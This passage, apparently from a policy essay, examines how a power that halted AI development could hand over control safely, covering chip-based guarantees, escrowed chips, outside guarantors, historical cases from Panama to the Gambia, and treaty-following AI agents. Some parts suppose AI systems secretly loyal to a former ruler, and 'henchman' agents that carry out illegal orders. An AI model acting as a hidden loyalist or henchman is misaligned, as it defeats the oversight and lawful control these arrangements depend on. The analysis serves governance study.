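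An enemy might still use false satellite signals to make an interceptor register that it had left the permitted area. A physical limit is more reliable, because an interceptor with fuel for 100 kilometres can't reach a capital 1,000 kilometres away, whatever its software does, and inspectors can measure its fuel tank. Neither kind of limit prevents misuse within the permitted area. For example, an actor beside a busy strait could close it to shipping with weapons that never left its own airspace.

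### Guarantees built into chips

A fuel limit cannot restrict a hacking tool or an AI system that designs weapons, so the restriction would have to be built into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant casing, that can prove to outsiders what the chip has been used for or block forbidden work. The technology does not yet exist in a form that rival governments could rely on.

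One use they propose is a "sovereignty guarantee", an assurance that one state's AI development won't threaten another's independence. In one version, a state promises not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. In the other, it promises not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that could be used to attack them. It uses the chips in its drones and other AI-controlled weapons to show that those weapons are set up only for defence. An AI system that understood the ordinary meaning of "offence" and "defence" might refuse to take part in an attack. A former stabilizing actor could offer the second version to show that the force it had kept was defensive.

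Aarne and Petrie acknowledge weaknesses in both. Confirming that a state was not working on anything that could undermine nuclear deterrence might eventually mean monitoring all of its research. They call defence-only weapons one of the most speculative ideas in their report. Conquering enemy territory clearly isn't defence, but it is unclear whether striking missile launchers there is. An owner at war might also replace the restricted chips with ordinary ones. The problem is no easier in a civilian setting, since a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs.

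They also expect states that are behind in AI to be wary of sovereignty guarantees, because by the time somebody invents a dangerous technology that the guarantee didn't foresee, those states would be too far behind to object. After a handover the former actor would be the one falling behind, so it should be wary of accepting such a guarantee from its successor as a substitute for its own defences.

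Production checks would be more likely to catch large-scale tampering than small-scale tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised devices through, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, but with ten compromised devices the chance would be about 1%. Ten would be too few to train a powerful model, but Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out an existing one.

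Control of the chips is a form of power. Some designs require a regular operating licence, a signed permission without which the chip stops working. If the successor issued licences for the actor's chips, it could switch off the actor's defences just before a raid. If the actor issued them for the successor's chips, it would have the off-switch that made the handover nominal in the earlier example. Aarne and Petrie propose that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough, so that a chip stops working only if all of them refuse.

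### The Panama Canal

The United States kept a right to use force when it gave up the Panama Canal, and it and Panama have argued about that right ever since. It had controlled the canal and a strip of land on either side since the early twentieth century. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties. One set the handover of the canal for the end of 1999. The other, the Neutrality Treaty, has no end date and commits both countries to keeping the canal open to ships of all nations. Soon afterwards the two leaders issued a statement that gave each country the right to act against threats to the canal but denied the United States any right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs.

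The US Senate wanted a stronger right of defence in the Panama Canal treaties, so it added a condition allowing either country to take whatever steps it thought necessary, including military force inside Panama, if the canal closed or somebody interfered with its operation. The Senate then approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than the two-thirds it needed. The United States would probably not have handed over the canal without keeping some right to defend it.

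In December 1989 more than 20,000 American troops invaded Panama and overthrew its ruler, General Manuel Noriega, whom American prosecutors had charged with drug trafficking. The United States had promised within the previous dozen years not to interfere in Panama's politics. About half of the troops were already in the country to guard the canal, on bases that the United States was entitled to keep until 1999. President George H. W. Bush's stated reasons for the invasion were to protect the canal treaties and American lives, defend democracy and fight the drug trade. The canal had been open until the invasion briefly closed it. The United Nations General Assembly condemned the invasion as a flagrant violation of international law.

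The Americans closed their bases anyway and handed over the canal on 31 December 1999. Balboa News' *Panama Rejects U.S. Claim of Joint Canal Control* (2026) notes that under the Neutrality Treaty only Panama may operate the canal after that date, although both countries must maintain its neutrality.

The retained right mattered little for the next quarter of a century. According to La Estrella de Panamá's *Trump insiste en vincular a China con el Canal de Panamá* (2026), Donald Trump complained of "exorbitant" tolls on 21 December 2024 and threatened to demand the canal back. Early in 2025 he argued that the United States should regain control because of Chinese influence, which Panama denied. That February his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Panama that China's position around the canal violated the Neutrality Treaty and that the United States might have to act to protect its rights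 under it. The United States was now using a clause about keeping the canal open to ships in a dispute over who could run the nearby ports.

Panama kept the canal but made concessions to the United States. In an April 2025 joint statement, the two countries promised closer security cooperation and work on compensating the United States for the tolls its warships pay. ABC Color's *Trump destaca alianza con Panamá y habla de nueva oportunidades económicas conjuntas* (2026) reports that American troops now rotate through Panama for training, and that a Hong Kong company has left two ports after Panama's courts struck down its contract to run them. It is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed to these changes. On 10 November 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, claimed that the two countries control the canal together. Panama's foreign minister replied the next day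 that it belonged exclusively to Panamanians, according to Infobae's *Panamá rechaza afirmación de Estados Unidos sobre control conjunto del Canal* (2026). In London at the start of December, President José Raúl Mulino reaffirmed the canal's neutrality but announced no new commitment, according to Balboa News' *Mulino Reaffirms Panama Canal Neutrality in London* (2026).

This case offers evidence about how a retained right changes, but none that retained force keeps a former ruler safe, because Panama could never have hurt the United States. The treaty's wording limited the United States to defending the canal, but the United States decided for itself what threatened the canal and was strong enough to act on its decision. American strength would have worried Panama even without the treaty, but the clause gave the United States a legal argument for its pressure.

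### Yemen after Saleh

Ali Abdullah Saleh kept troops when he left power. He had ruled North Yemen, and then all of Yemen, since 1978. Mass protests began in early 2011, much of the army split, and a bomb in his palace mosque badly injured him that June. In November he signed a deal, brokered by the neighbouring Gulf states, to hand over power to his vice-president, Abd Rabbu Mansour Hadi. Parliament gave Saleh complete immunity from prosecution in January 2012, and Hadi, the only candidate, won an election the next month.

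The deal let Saleh stay in the country and in politics. He remained head of the ruling party, which kept half the seats in the new cabinet. His son commanded the Republican Guard, the best-equipped force in the army, and other relatives held senior posts in the security services and the air force. When Hadi dismissed Saleh's half-brother as head of the air force in April 2012, the half-brother refused for more than two weeks to step down, and his supporters shut the capital's airport for a day. Hadi eventually broke up the Republican Guard and sent Saleh's son abroad as an ambassador. By 2013 the family had lost most of its formal commands, but many officers and soldiers were still loyal to it.

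Saleh then made an alliance with the Houthis, an armed movement from northern Yemen that he had fought in six rounds of war between 2004 and 2010. On 21 September 2014 the Houthis took the capital, Sanaa, with little resistance from army units, many of which were loyal to Saleh. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on him that November. Hadi fled the capital in early 2015, a Saudi-led coalition began bombing, and Saleh soon publicly acknowledged the alliance. In December 2017 he turned against the Houthis and offered talks to the Saudis, and the Houthis killed him two days later.

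Saleh's immunity worked only in that no Yemeni court tried him. It did not hold him to his side of the bargain, because he had immunity whether or not he stayed in politics. He may have feared that Hadi's purge would leave him defenceless, or he may have wanted power back for himself or his son. An outsider could not have told these motives apart in 2012. His soldiers did not keep him safe in the end, because he used them to empower an ally that was stronger than he was.

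Yemen differs from the AI case in two ways. Saleh never dominated his rivals as a stabilizing actor would, and Hadi inherited a weak state with little control over its own army. A successor that received most of the world's military power would be harder to overthrow than Hadi was. But Hadi knew who the commanders were and could post them abroad, while a successor could not identify secretly loyal AI systems so easily.

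### What an ideal shield would still leave behind

Here are the five questions for the two cases and for an imaginary active shield that has a short fixed range and meets all of Patell and Guest's conditions.

| Question | American right to defend the canal | Saleh's troops and party | Ideal active shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Send troops into Panama to keep the canal open and neutral | Fight the government, or obstruct it in cabinet | Stop attacks on a fixed area |
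| Who triggers it? | Washington, on its own judgement | Saleh and the commanders loyal to him | An attack that its sensors register |
| Any use but defence? | Yes, as leverage over ports and tolls | Yes, they helped the Houthis to take the capital | Hardly, but it protects whatever the actor does behind it |
| Who can revoke it? | Nobody without American consent | The president could remove commanders, but not their men's loyalty | Nobody without the actor's consent |
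| When does it end? | Never | No date | When new weapons can defeat it |

The shield is far better than the two historical cases in who triggers it and what else it can do. It is no easier to revoke than the canal clause, and it can't be, because a shield that the successor could switch off would protect nobody.

The main danger of a defensive shield is that the actor could build dangerous AI behind it after stopping everyone else from doing so. A former stabilizing actor would have some of the world's best AI researchers, perhaps a copy of its own models, and a place that no army could enter. The successor would have to inspect the actor's data centres as thoroughly as anyone else's, so the shield would need to let inspectors in.

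If the actor ever turned the inspectors away, the successor could not force its way in, but it could refuse to sell the actor chips and electricity, and stop ships and aircraft before they came within range of the shield. A short-range shield could not break such a blockade, so it would protect the actor less well than the actor would like, since a vengeful successor could use a blockade too. A shield with enough range to keep the actor's trade routes open by force would also let it threaten its neighbours' trade.

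## Outside guarantors and assets held by third parties

A former stabilizing actor that could not break a blockade by itself might have an ally that could. If a third state, called a guarantor, promises to punish the successor for retaliating, the actor can give up its weapons and still hope for protection. Because the guarantor holds the means of enforcement, the actor can't use them to bully its successor. But the actor then depends on the guarantor's willingness to act, possibly decades later and at the guarantor's own expense.

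### What a guarantor needs

A guarantor must be able to harm the successor more than the successor would gain by retaliating. This may take much less power than conquering it would. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could seriously harm any government that depended on new chips. This leverage would disappear if the successor used AI to work out how to build the machines itself.

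A guarantor also needs a reason to use its power when the guarantee is tested. In August 1993 Rwanda's government and a rebel army signed a peace agreement, and the United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers to help carry it out. When the genocide began the following April, the killers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270, and at least half a million people died. The outside powers were strong enough to intervene, but they did not care enough about Rwanda to accept the losses.

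Finally, a guarantor must be independent of both sides. A friend of the successor will find excuses for a breach, while a friend of the former actor may punish the successor whenever the actor asks, which would leave the actor with some of its power. Independent guarantors with a strong interest in the actor's safety are hard to find, since the states that care most about it will usually be the actor's allies. The best candidates may be states that want the promise kept for their own reasons, such as a nuclear power that might one day have to negotiate a similar exit.

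### Civil wars with and without a guarantor

Most of the evidence on outside guarantors comes from civil wars, in which the side that disarms is at the mercy of its recent enemies. Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), compared wars fought between 1940 and 1990. Negotiation ended 55% of the wars between states but only 20% of the civil wars. Of 41 civil wars, 17 reached formal talks, and eight of those ended in a settlement. Negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the groups' original goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when none did.

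Walter attributes these failures to the commitment problem. A country's two armies have to merge into one, and a group that hands in its weapons can no longer defend itself or enforce the rest of the bargain. Her later article *Designing Transitions from Civil War* stresses that the failures would otherwise be odd, since more than half of the groups that negotiated went back to a war that might destroy them.

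Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2002) extends the data to every civil war fought between 1940 and 1992 and treats starting talks, compromising and carrying out the deal as separate decisions. It concludes that groups carry out a settlement when they have both an outside security guarantee while they disarm and a guaranteed share of power in the first postwar government. The second condition fits poorly with a handover, because an actor with a guaranteed share of government keeps some of its power.

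Critics object that guarantors may choose wars that are easier to settle. A government that doesn't want to lose soldiers will prefer to guarantee a peace that would have lasted anyway. Suppose that ten settlements are easy and hold nine times in ten, ten are hard and hold three times in ten, and guarantors make no difference. If they back eight of the easy settlements and two of the hard ones, 78% of the guaranteed settlements will hold and only 42% of the others.

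Virginia Page Fortna tested this suspicion on peacekeeping in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008). She found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile, so a simple comparison understates their effect. After allowing for this, she estimated that they cut the risk of another war by more than half. Her finding is good evidence against the objection for peacekeeping, but it only partly answers it for Walter's result. A state that promises to fight has more to lose than one that lends a few hundred observers, so it has more reason to avoid hard cases.

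Fortna also found that missions without a mandate to fight did about as well as those with one. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* uses that region's settlements to question whether forceful guarantees are necessary. In El Salvador, the guerrillas disarmed in 1992 under the eyes of UN observers who could not have protected them from the army. Observers can help two frightened sides see that neither is cheating. They would help a former stabilizing actor less if its successor wanted revenge and did not care about being seen taking it.

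Among Walter's cases, Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, most closely resembles a handover. In 1979 its white-minority government agreed to give up power, and Britain supervised the transition with more than a thousand Commonwealth troops, who left soon after the 1980 election. The new constitution reserved a fifth of the seats in the lower house for white voters and protected landowners from forced sales for ten years. The last white prime minister, Ian Smith, went on living in the country and never stood trial. But from 2000, when no outside force remained to prevent it, the government seized most of the white-owned commercial farms. A settlement can count as a success in Walter's data even if its protections don't last nearly as long as a stabilizing actor would need.

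### What Ukraine received in 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In December 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons and signed the Budapest Memorandum with the United States, Britain and Russia. The memorandum was a page and a half long, and by 1996 the last warheads had left for Russia, according to Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026).

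The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments, but none of them promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because they reserved "guarantees" for allies they had promised to fight for. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use words that mean "guarantees", and the Americans put on record that they understood them in the weaker sense.

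In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea. Ukraine asked for the consultations, and its foreign minister met his American and British counterparts in Paris. The Russian foreign minister was also in the city but did not join them. President Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and, after Russia's full invasion in 2022, sent weapons, but neither sent troops to fight. The United States spent roughly $65 billion on security assistance in the three years after the invasion, according to Brookings' *Security Guarantees for Ukraine*.

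The United States and Britain did nearly everything they had promised. The arrangement failed because they had promised so little, and because the attacker, Russia, was one of the three states that had made promises and had a veto in the Security Council. A stabilizing actor could insist on excluding the successor from any body that decides whether a breach has occurred. It should also expect an argument like Putin's, since a successor's new government might claim that a revolution or a new constitution had released it from old promises.

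A stabilizing actor could demand more than Ukraine could. Ukraine was poor, newly independent and under pressure from all three powers, and it could not easily have used the nuclear weapons. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to hand over anything until the guarantee was in force.

### The guarantees Ukraine has negotiated since 2025

In August 2025 the American envoy Steve Witkoff said that Putin had agreed to let the United States and Europe offer Ukraine protection resembling NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all (Fortune, 2025). That December, American officials offered "Article 5-like" guarantees during talks in Berlin (Holland and Mason, *Ukraine could gain NATO-like security assurances in US-proposed Russia peace deal*, 2025). A senior official said that a text was ready to go to the Senate (Ukrainska Pravda, *US confirms it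 is ready to ratify security guarantees agreement for Ukraine*, 2025). A draft allied statement added American backing for a European-led force (Bloomberg, *US to Promise Ukraine Support to Counter New Russian Attacks*, 2026).

Almost a year later the guarantees were still under negotiation. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine met their allies in Berlin and reported "a broad consensus" in the German government's *Joint Statement* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Лідери України, Німеччини, Франції та Британії закликали РФ до енергетичного перемир'я* summarises the terms. The guarantees would start as soon as a ceasefire did. The United States would lead ceasefire monitoring, and European states would lead a multinational force in Ukraine with American support. The allies would also support Ukraine's army for the long term and be legally bound to take measures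 to restore peace if Russia attacked again.

The statement did not settle what those measures would be. President Volodymyr Zelensky said after the meeting that he was not sure everyone understood Article 5 in the same way, and asked what the partners would actually do after a new attack (*Zelenski od ZDA zahteva jasne odgovore*). He defines a guarantee as a written promise that if Putin attacks Ukraine, President Donald Trump will attack Putin (UA.News' *Zelenskyy explained what security guarantees the U.S. should provide to Ukraine*). NATO's treaty promises less, obliging each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary". Eric Ciaramella, a former American intelligence official whose views Brookings summarises, argues that NATO's promise is credible mainly because of decades of joint planning, exercises and shared command. If he is right, the planned force's first drill may matter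 as much as the wording of the guarantee. The drill, held in Poland, involved about 2,800 troops from 11 of the 24 countries that have pledged to join the force, according to YAC News' *Britain and France complete first drill of post-war Ukraine force* (2026).

The American part is the least certain. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said in Berlin that Trump was open to an Article 5-like guarantee for Ukraine and that Russia was "comfortable" with the idea, but the consequences of a violation needed more work (Hindustan Times' *US envoy Kushner says Trump 'open' to NATO-style security guarantee for Ukraine*). He later said that Congress would have to approve it, and that Trump would agree only if it served American interests and was extremely unlikely ever to be triggered (Fakti.bg's *Kushner*). This is what Walter's critics would predict, since the guarantor wants to promise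 protection only where it expects never to have to provide it.

Trump said a day after the Berlin meeting that he did not want to discuss guarantees until there was a peace deal. On 23 November Kyiv said that it had yet to see a single commitment in writing (Zoria, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, 2026). A week later Zelensky discussed specific options in Kyiv with the commander of American forces in Europe (UA.News, *Zelenskyy Summarized the Results of Talks with the U.S. and the EU*, 2026). On 2 December NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that the United States would take part, but he did not say how (UNN, *Security Guarantees for Ukraine*, 2026). Three days later, Ukraine and its European partners were still urging Russia to agree on a date for talks (Report.az, *US, Ukraine and Europe coordinate next steps for talks with Russia*, 2026).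 So no guarantee was in force in early December 2026.

Trump's order of events would be the worst one for a stabilizing actor, because the actor would give up its power before learning what protected it. Ciaramella warns against the opposite order, in which a ceasefire waits until every security arrangement is final. People would keep dying during the delay. Delaying a handover in the same way would give the actor an excuse to stay in power, so the other side would want a deadline for agreeing on the guarantee.

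Ukraine would also keep a large army. Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case's *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026) describes outside guarantees as a supplement to that army. A delay by the guarantor is less dangerous for a country that can hold out for some months than for a company with a few dozen guards.

### Yahya Jammeh's departure from the Gambia

The Gambia in 2017 is a better match for the stabilizing actor's leaders, because a ruler who feared prosecution left after outside bodies promised to protect him. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled since a 1994 coup, lost the December 2016 election to Adama Barrow and at first accepted the result. A prominent member of Barrow's coalition then told a British newspaper that Jammeh would face prosecution within a year. Two days later, Jammeh rejected the result. Nobody knows how much the remark influenced him, but promises of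 safety are meant to prevent this kind of reversal.

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent presidents to negotiate with Jammeh, then moved troops to the border. On 19 January 2017 Barrow took the oath of office in neighbouring Senegal, the UN Security Council backed ECOWAS, and soldiers crossed into the Gambia. They paused for a last round of talks, and on 21 January Jammeh flew into exile, eventually settling in Equatorial Guinea.

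That day ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations published a joint declaration. They promised to work with the Gambian government to ensure Jammeh's security, dignity and rights as a citizen, party leader and former head of state. They also promised to work with it to prevent the seizure of property that lawfully belonged to him or his family. Under the declaration, he could return whenever he chose, and ECOWAS would halt its military operation.

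Jammeh's supporters have treated the declaration as a binding agreement. His opponents reply that nobody signed it, that Barrow's government was not a party, and that it does not mention immunity or amnesty. The opponents' case seems stronger. The three organisations promised only to "work with" the government, and the rights they listed were those Jammeh already had under Gambian law, which also allows courts to try former presidents. The declaration protected his property only if he had acquired it lawfully.

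Within months the new government froze Jammeh's assets, and a commission of inquiry later found that he had taken more than $300 million of public money. In 2021 a truth commission recommended prosecuting him for killings, torture and rape, and the government later accepted the recommendation. In December 2024 ECOWAS, one of the bodies that had promised to look after his security, approved a special tribunal for crimes of the Jammeh era, to be set up jointly with the Gambia and meant to try him.

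ECOWAS did not clearly break its promise, since a fair trial is compatible with a former president's legal rights. But it was never independent, because it had sent troops to install Barrow, and they stayed for years to protect him. Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, protected Jammeh far better by keeping him in his country. Obiang, who has held power since 1979, said that leaders who ought to leave office needed to know that nobody would harass them. He had a personal interest in that principle, as a nuclear power might have in the example above.

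Exile would protect a stabilizing actor's leaders only if some country lay beyond the successor's reach. It would not protect their company's data centres or the population of their home state.

### How escrow works

A guarantor that must go to war to keep its promise will always be tempted not to. Its task is easier if it already holds something the successor values. In an escrow arrangement, a party to an agreement deposits assets with a third party, the custodian, which returns them only if the depositor keeps its promise.

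States have placed assets with third parties before. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and the United States froze Iran's assets. Under the agreement that ended the crisis in January 1981, the United States moved about $8 billion of those assets into an account at the Bank of England controlled by Algeria's central bank, so neither government had to trust the other. When Algeria certified that the 52 remaining hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money, partly to Iran and partly to pay off Iran's debts.

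A second account, set up to pay American claims against Iran, lasted much longer. It started with $1 billion, and Iran promised to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Iran did so for about a decade and then stopped. Escrow worked well for a single exchange that took hours but less well for an obligation that ran for many years. Protection after a handover would also have to last many years.

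Patell and Guest consider escrow as a way for the United States to promise that it won't exploit a decisive advantage. The United States would deposit money, other assets or computing power, and lose them if it attacked. They find three difficulties with this.

The first problem is that if the custodian returns the deposit on a fixed date or when AI reaches some milestone, an aggressive state can wait until it has its assets back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that the owner can keep using, so that the custodian never has to return it. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Another option is to return the deposit only long after the milestone, which would at least give adversaries a safe period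 to negotiate or catch up.

The second difficulty is setting the amount. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government may be too large for any government to agree to, and the power-shift problem could later make even that deposit trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

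The third is theft, since a state with overwhelming military power could take its deposit back by force. The custodian could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone else. The aggressor would then have to strike its victim and the custodian at the same time, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

### A deposit by the successor

After a handover, the deposit should come from the successor, which would lose it if it retaliated. The stabilizing actor can arrange this more easily than an adversary could in Patell and Guest's case, because it controls the assets before the handover. It could send a fifth of its chips directly to custodians, rather than wait for the successor to deposit them, and send the rest to the successor. The successor would have the right to use the custodians' chips remotely for as long as it kept its promise.

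The protection lasts only until the custodian has returned too much of the deposit to deter retaliation. Suppose the successor would gain 20 by retaliating, the deposit is worth 50, and there is an 80% chance that the custodian would confiscate it. The successor would expect to lose 40, so it doesn't retaliate. If the custodian returns the deposit in equal yearly parts over forty years, half is left after twenty years and the expected loss has fallen to 20. After that, the successor would expect to gain more than it loses by retaliating. If the deposit protects only a few people, the custodian can keep all of it until the last of them dies. A state or a company has no natural lifespan, so protecting it requires keeping the deposit abroad indefinitely.

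Unlike gold, chips kept abroad become outdated within a few years. The deposit therefore loses its value unless the successor keeps sending new ones, and Iran's account suggests that the successor might stop. A rule could require the successor to keep a fixed share of all its computing power, say a fifth, in the custodians' territory. The deposit would then grow with the successor's wealth, which eases the problem of how large it should be. Falling below that share would count as a breach and give the former actor some warning.

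The custodians would also hold a large stock of the chips that the halt took away from everyone else. If they could run the chips for their own purposes, one of them might build the dangerous AI that the actor had stopped. The chips would need locks that let the custodians disable them but not use them, so the weaknesses of hardware locks would be a problem here too.

Somebody has to receive forfeited assets that aren't destroyed. If they went to the former actor, it would have a reason to provoke or fake a breach. A custodian that could keep them would have a reason to find a breach where there was none. It would be safer to destroy the assets or share them among countries that had no part in deciding whether a breach occurred.

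It is also easier to dispute whether an arrest breaks the guarantee than whether a missile strike does. The successor might charge a former leader with tax evasion and insist that the case had nothing to do with the halt. The agreement would have to name a court that could decide whether the two were connected.

### A guarantor strong enough to rule

A successor that inherited a decisive strategic advantage could ignore any outside guarantor, and could take its deposit back by force unless the custodians destroyed it first. A guarantor that could stop such a successor would have to be at least as strong, and would itself be the dominant power. The former actor would then need protection from the guarantor, and a second guarantor would raise the same problem.

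A guarantor may seize territory it promised to protect, as Turkey did in Cyprus. When the island became independent from Britain in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey signed a treaty that guaranteed its independence and constitution. Each reserved a right to act alone if joint action proved impossible, but only to restore the arrangements the treaty had created. In July 1974 Greece's military government breached the treaty by backing a coup against the president of Cyprus. Turkey invoked the treaty and invaded five days later. The coup soon collapsed, but Turkish troops stayed and still control more than a third of the island.

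This problem has no solution if one successor inherits everything, so the actor has another reason to destroy or divide part of its power at the handover. Dividing it is also risky, because rivals with comparable AI might start racing again. But a guarantor can be much weaker than the successor, since it only has to threaten a loss greater than the successor's gain from revenge. If the successor holds 60% of the world's military and computing power and five other states hold 8% each, none of the five could rule the world, but each could still take away something the successor values.

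### Several weaker guarantors

With several guarantors, the agreement has to say how many must agree before the successor loses its deposit. Suppose five states hold a joint deposit worth 50. If the successor retaliates, each state votes for forfeiture with a probability of 70%. If the successor is falsely accused, each wrongly votes for forfeiture with a probability of 10%. The votes are independent. Deterrence depends on the difference between the successor's chance of losing the deposit if it retaliates and its chance of losing it if it does not.

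| Who must agree | Chance of forfeiture after retaliation | Chance of forfeiture after a false accusation | Extra loss expected from retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single guarantor | 70% | 10% | 30 |
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 41% | 29 |
| Three of five | 84% | 0.9% | 41 |
| All five | 17% | 0.001% | 8 |

A majority rule deters breaches best. If any one guarantor can act alone, the successor has a large chance of losing the deposit even when it keeps the agreement, so it has less reason to keep it. If all five must agree, the successor can breach the agreement and keep the deposit as long as one guarantor sides with it. The Security Council resembles this unanimity rule (the last row) when a permanent member commits the breach, since that member can block action with its own veto.

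These figures depend heavily on the votes being independent. A dominant successor could sway all five guarantors with the same trade deal or threat. If that cut each state's chance of voting for forfeiture to 40%, the majority would act after only 32% of breaches, and the successor's expected loss would fall to 15, less than its gain of 20. Each guarantor would also like the successor punished but would prefer the others to face its anger, so a state that expects the others to vote for forfeiture may abstain. A secret ballot would help a little, and automatic penalties might help more. The actor should also choose guarantors that don't all depend on the successor for the same thing, such as energy or AI services.

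Here are the five questions for two historical arrangements, a single dominant guarantor, and a deposit of chips with five custodians.

| Question | Budapest Memorandum | Jammeh's exile | One dominant guarantor | Chips held by five custodians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Bring about consultations | Keep Jammeh out of a Gambian court | Coerce or overthrow the successor | Cut the successor's computing power by a fifth |
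| Who triggers it? | Any signatory | Equatorial Guinea's president | The guarantor | Any three custodians |
| Any use but defence? | Hardly | Hardly, though the host could trade him for a favour | Yes, on any subject | Yes, if three custodians conspire |
| Who can revoke it? | Each signatory, by ignoring it | The president, or whoever replaces him | The guarantor | Three custodians, by refusing to act |
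| When does it end? | No date | When the host changes its mind | When the guarantor loses interest | On the agreed date, or never for a permanent deposit |

These arrangements leave the former actor little power, as long as it doesn't control the guarantors. This needs checking, because an actor that halted AI development would have had years to choose friendly governments, lend them money and build their computer systems. If three of the five custodians ran their ministries on AI secretly loyal to the former actor, that actor could threaten to confiscate a fifth of the successor's chips whenever it disliked a law. The successor should therefore choose some of the custodians, and inspectors should examine the AI systems of all five before any chips arrive.

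## Non-retaliation clauses enforced by AI

An outside guarantor may choose not to act when the successor breaks its word. A successor that governs with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, could offer protection that doesn't depend on anyone's decision. It could use only agents that refuse to take part in retaliation. A later government that wanted revenge would then have to act without the help of most of its administration.

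### Agents that refuse illegal orders

The idea comes from work on how governments should use AI at home. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes agents that serve the person or body they work for but refuse to break the law on its behalf. It calls a loyal agent without this limit an "AI henchman". A human official given an illegal order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but a henchman would carry it out unless doing so was likely to hurt the person or body it serves. Anyone who wants to turn an elected government into a dictatorship needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and henchmen doing those jobs would cooperate. The paper therefore recommends that agents pass a test of lawfulness before a government gives them sensitive work.

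Earlier schemes for law-abiding software relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents follow a broad body of law. They also propose placing legal duties on the agents themselves. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel to this in Spanish law.

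Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to agreements between states. A treaty-following agent follows its instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. The agent has no legal duties of its own. Its developers use the treaty's text to limit what it will do, much as companies already train models on a written set of principles.

Maas and Olasunkanmi address a problem similar to the one the former actor faces. A state that is behind in AI may doubt the leader's promise to share the benefits, since the leader could break it once it was far ahead. If the leader's own AI agents would refuse to carry out a breach, the promise might become almost irrevocable. Agents willing to break a treaty for their principal's benefit would make even an honest state hard to trust, because they might do so without orders, and outsiders could not tell whether the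 state had ordered the breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi write mainly about treaties on AI itself but mention alliance guarantees as a possible extension. A non-retaliation clause would be a similar extension.

### Building the clause

Suppose twelve leaders, a company and its home state hand over power to an international authority, and the treaty between them contains a non-retaliation clause. The clause would need six parts.

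1. Protected parties and forbidden acts. The clause lists the parties by name. A simple draft would forbid the successor to arrest, prosecute, sue, confiscate property from or attack any of them because of what they did in the halt before the handover.
2. A rule in the successor's agents. Every covered agent must refuse to carry out a forbidden act or help to plan one. If the rule bound only the justice ministry's agents, another ministry could do the work, so it has to cover the whole government. A domestic law would have to extend it to private companies' agents.
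3. A check before each action. In the procedure that Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch, the agent looks for treaty provisions that its goal or next step might breach, works through the plausible readings, and consults a tribunal's rulings if the text is unclear. It then estimates the chance of a breach and refuses if that chance exceeds an agreed limit. To save computing power, agents could do this in full only when a quick look suggests a problem, and could reuse the reasoning from similar cases.
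4. Inspection. Outsiders confirm that all the relevant agents carry the rule, and that their replacements do too.
5. A response to breach. The agent refuses and records the order, and somebody decides whether the successor should pay a penalty.
6. A procedure for amendment.

Treaties bind states, so a sophisticated agent might reason that the treaty doesn't bind it. The wording has to close this loophole, and Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest naming the covered model families in the text. The treaty could also make the successor responsible for whatever its agents do, so that the successor couldn't blame a breach on a malfunction.

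If the limit in the third part were 50%, an agent could help with an arrest that was almost as likely as not to be a breach. If it were 1%, hardly any agent would process a former leader's parking fine, since nobody can be 99% sure of an official's motives. Two limits would work better. The agent could proceed below 5%, refuse above 50%, and otherwise hold the instruction until the tribunal rules.

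### Four cases

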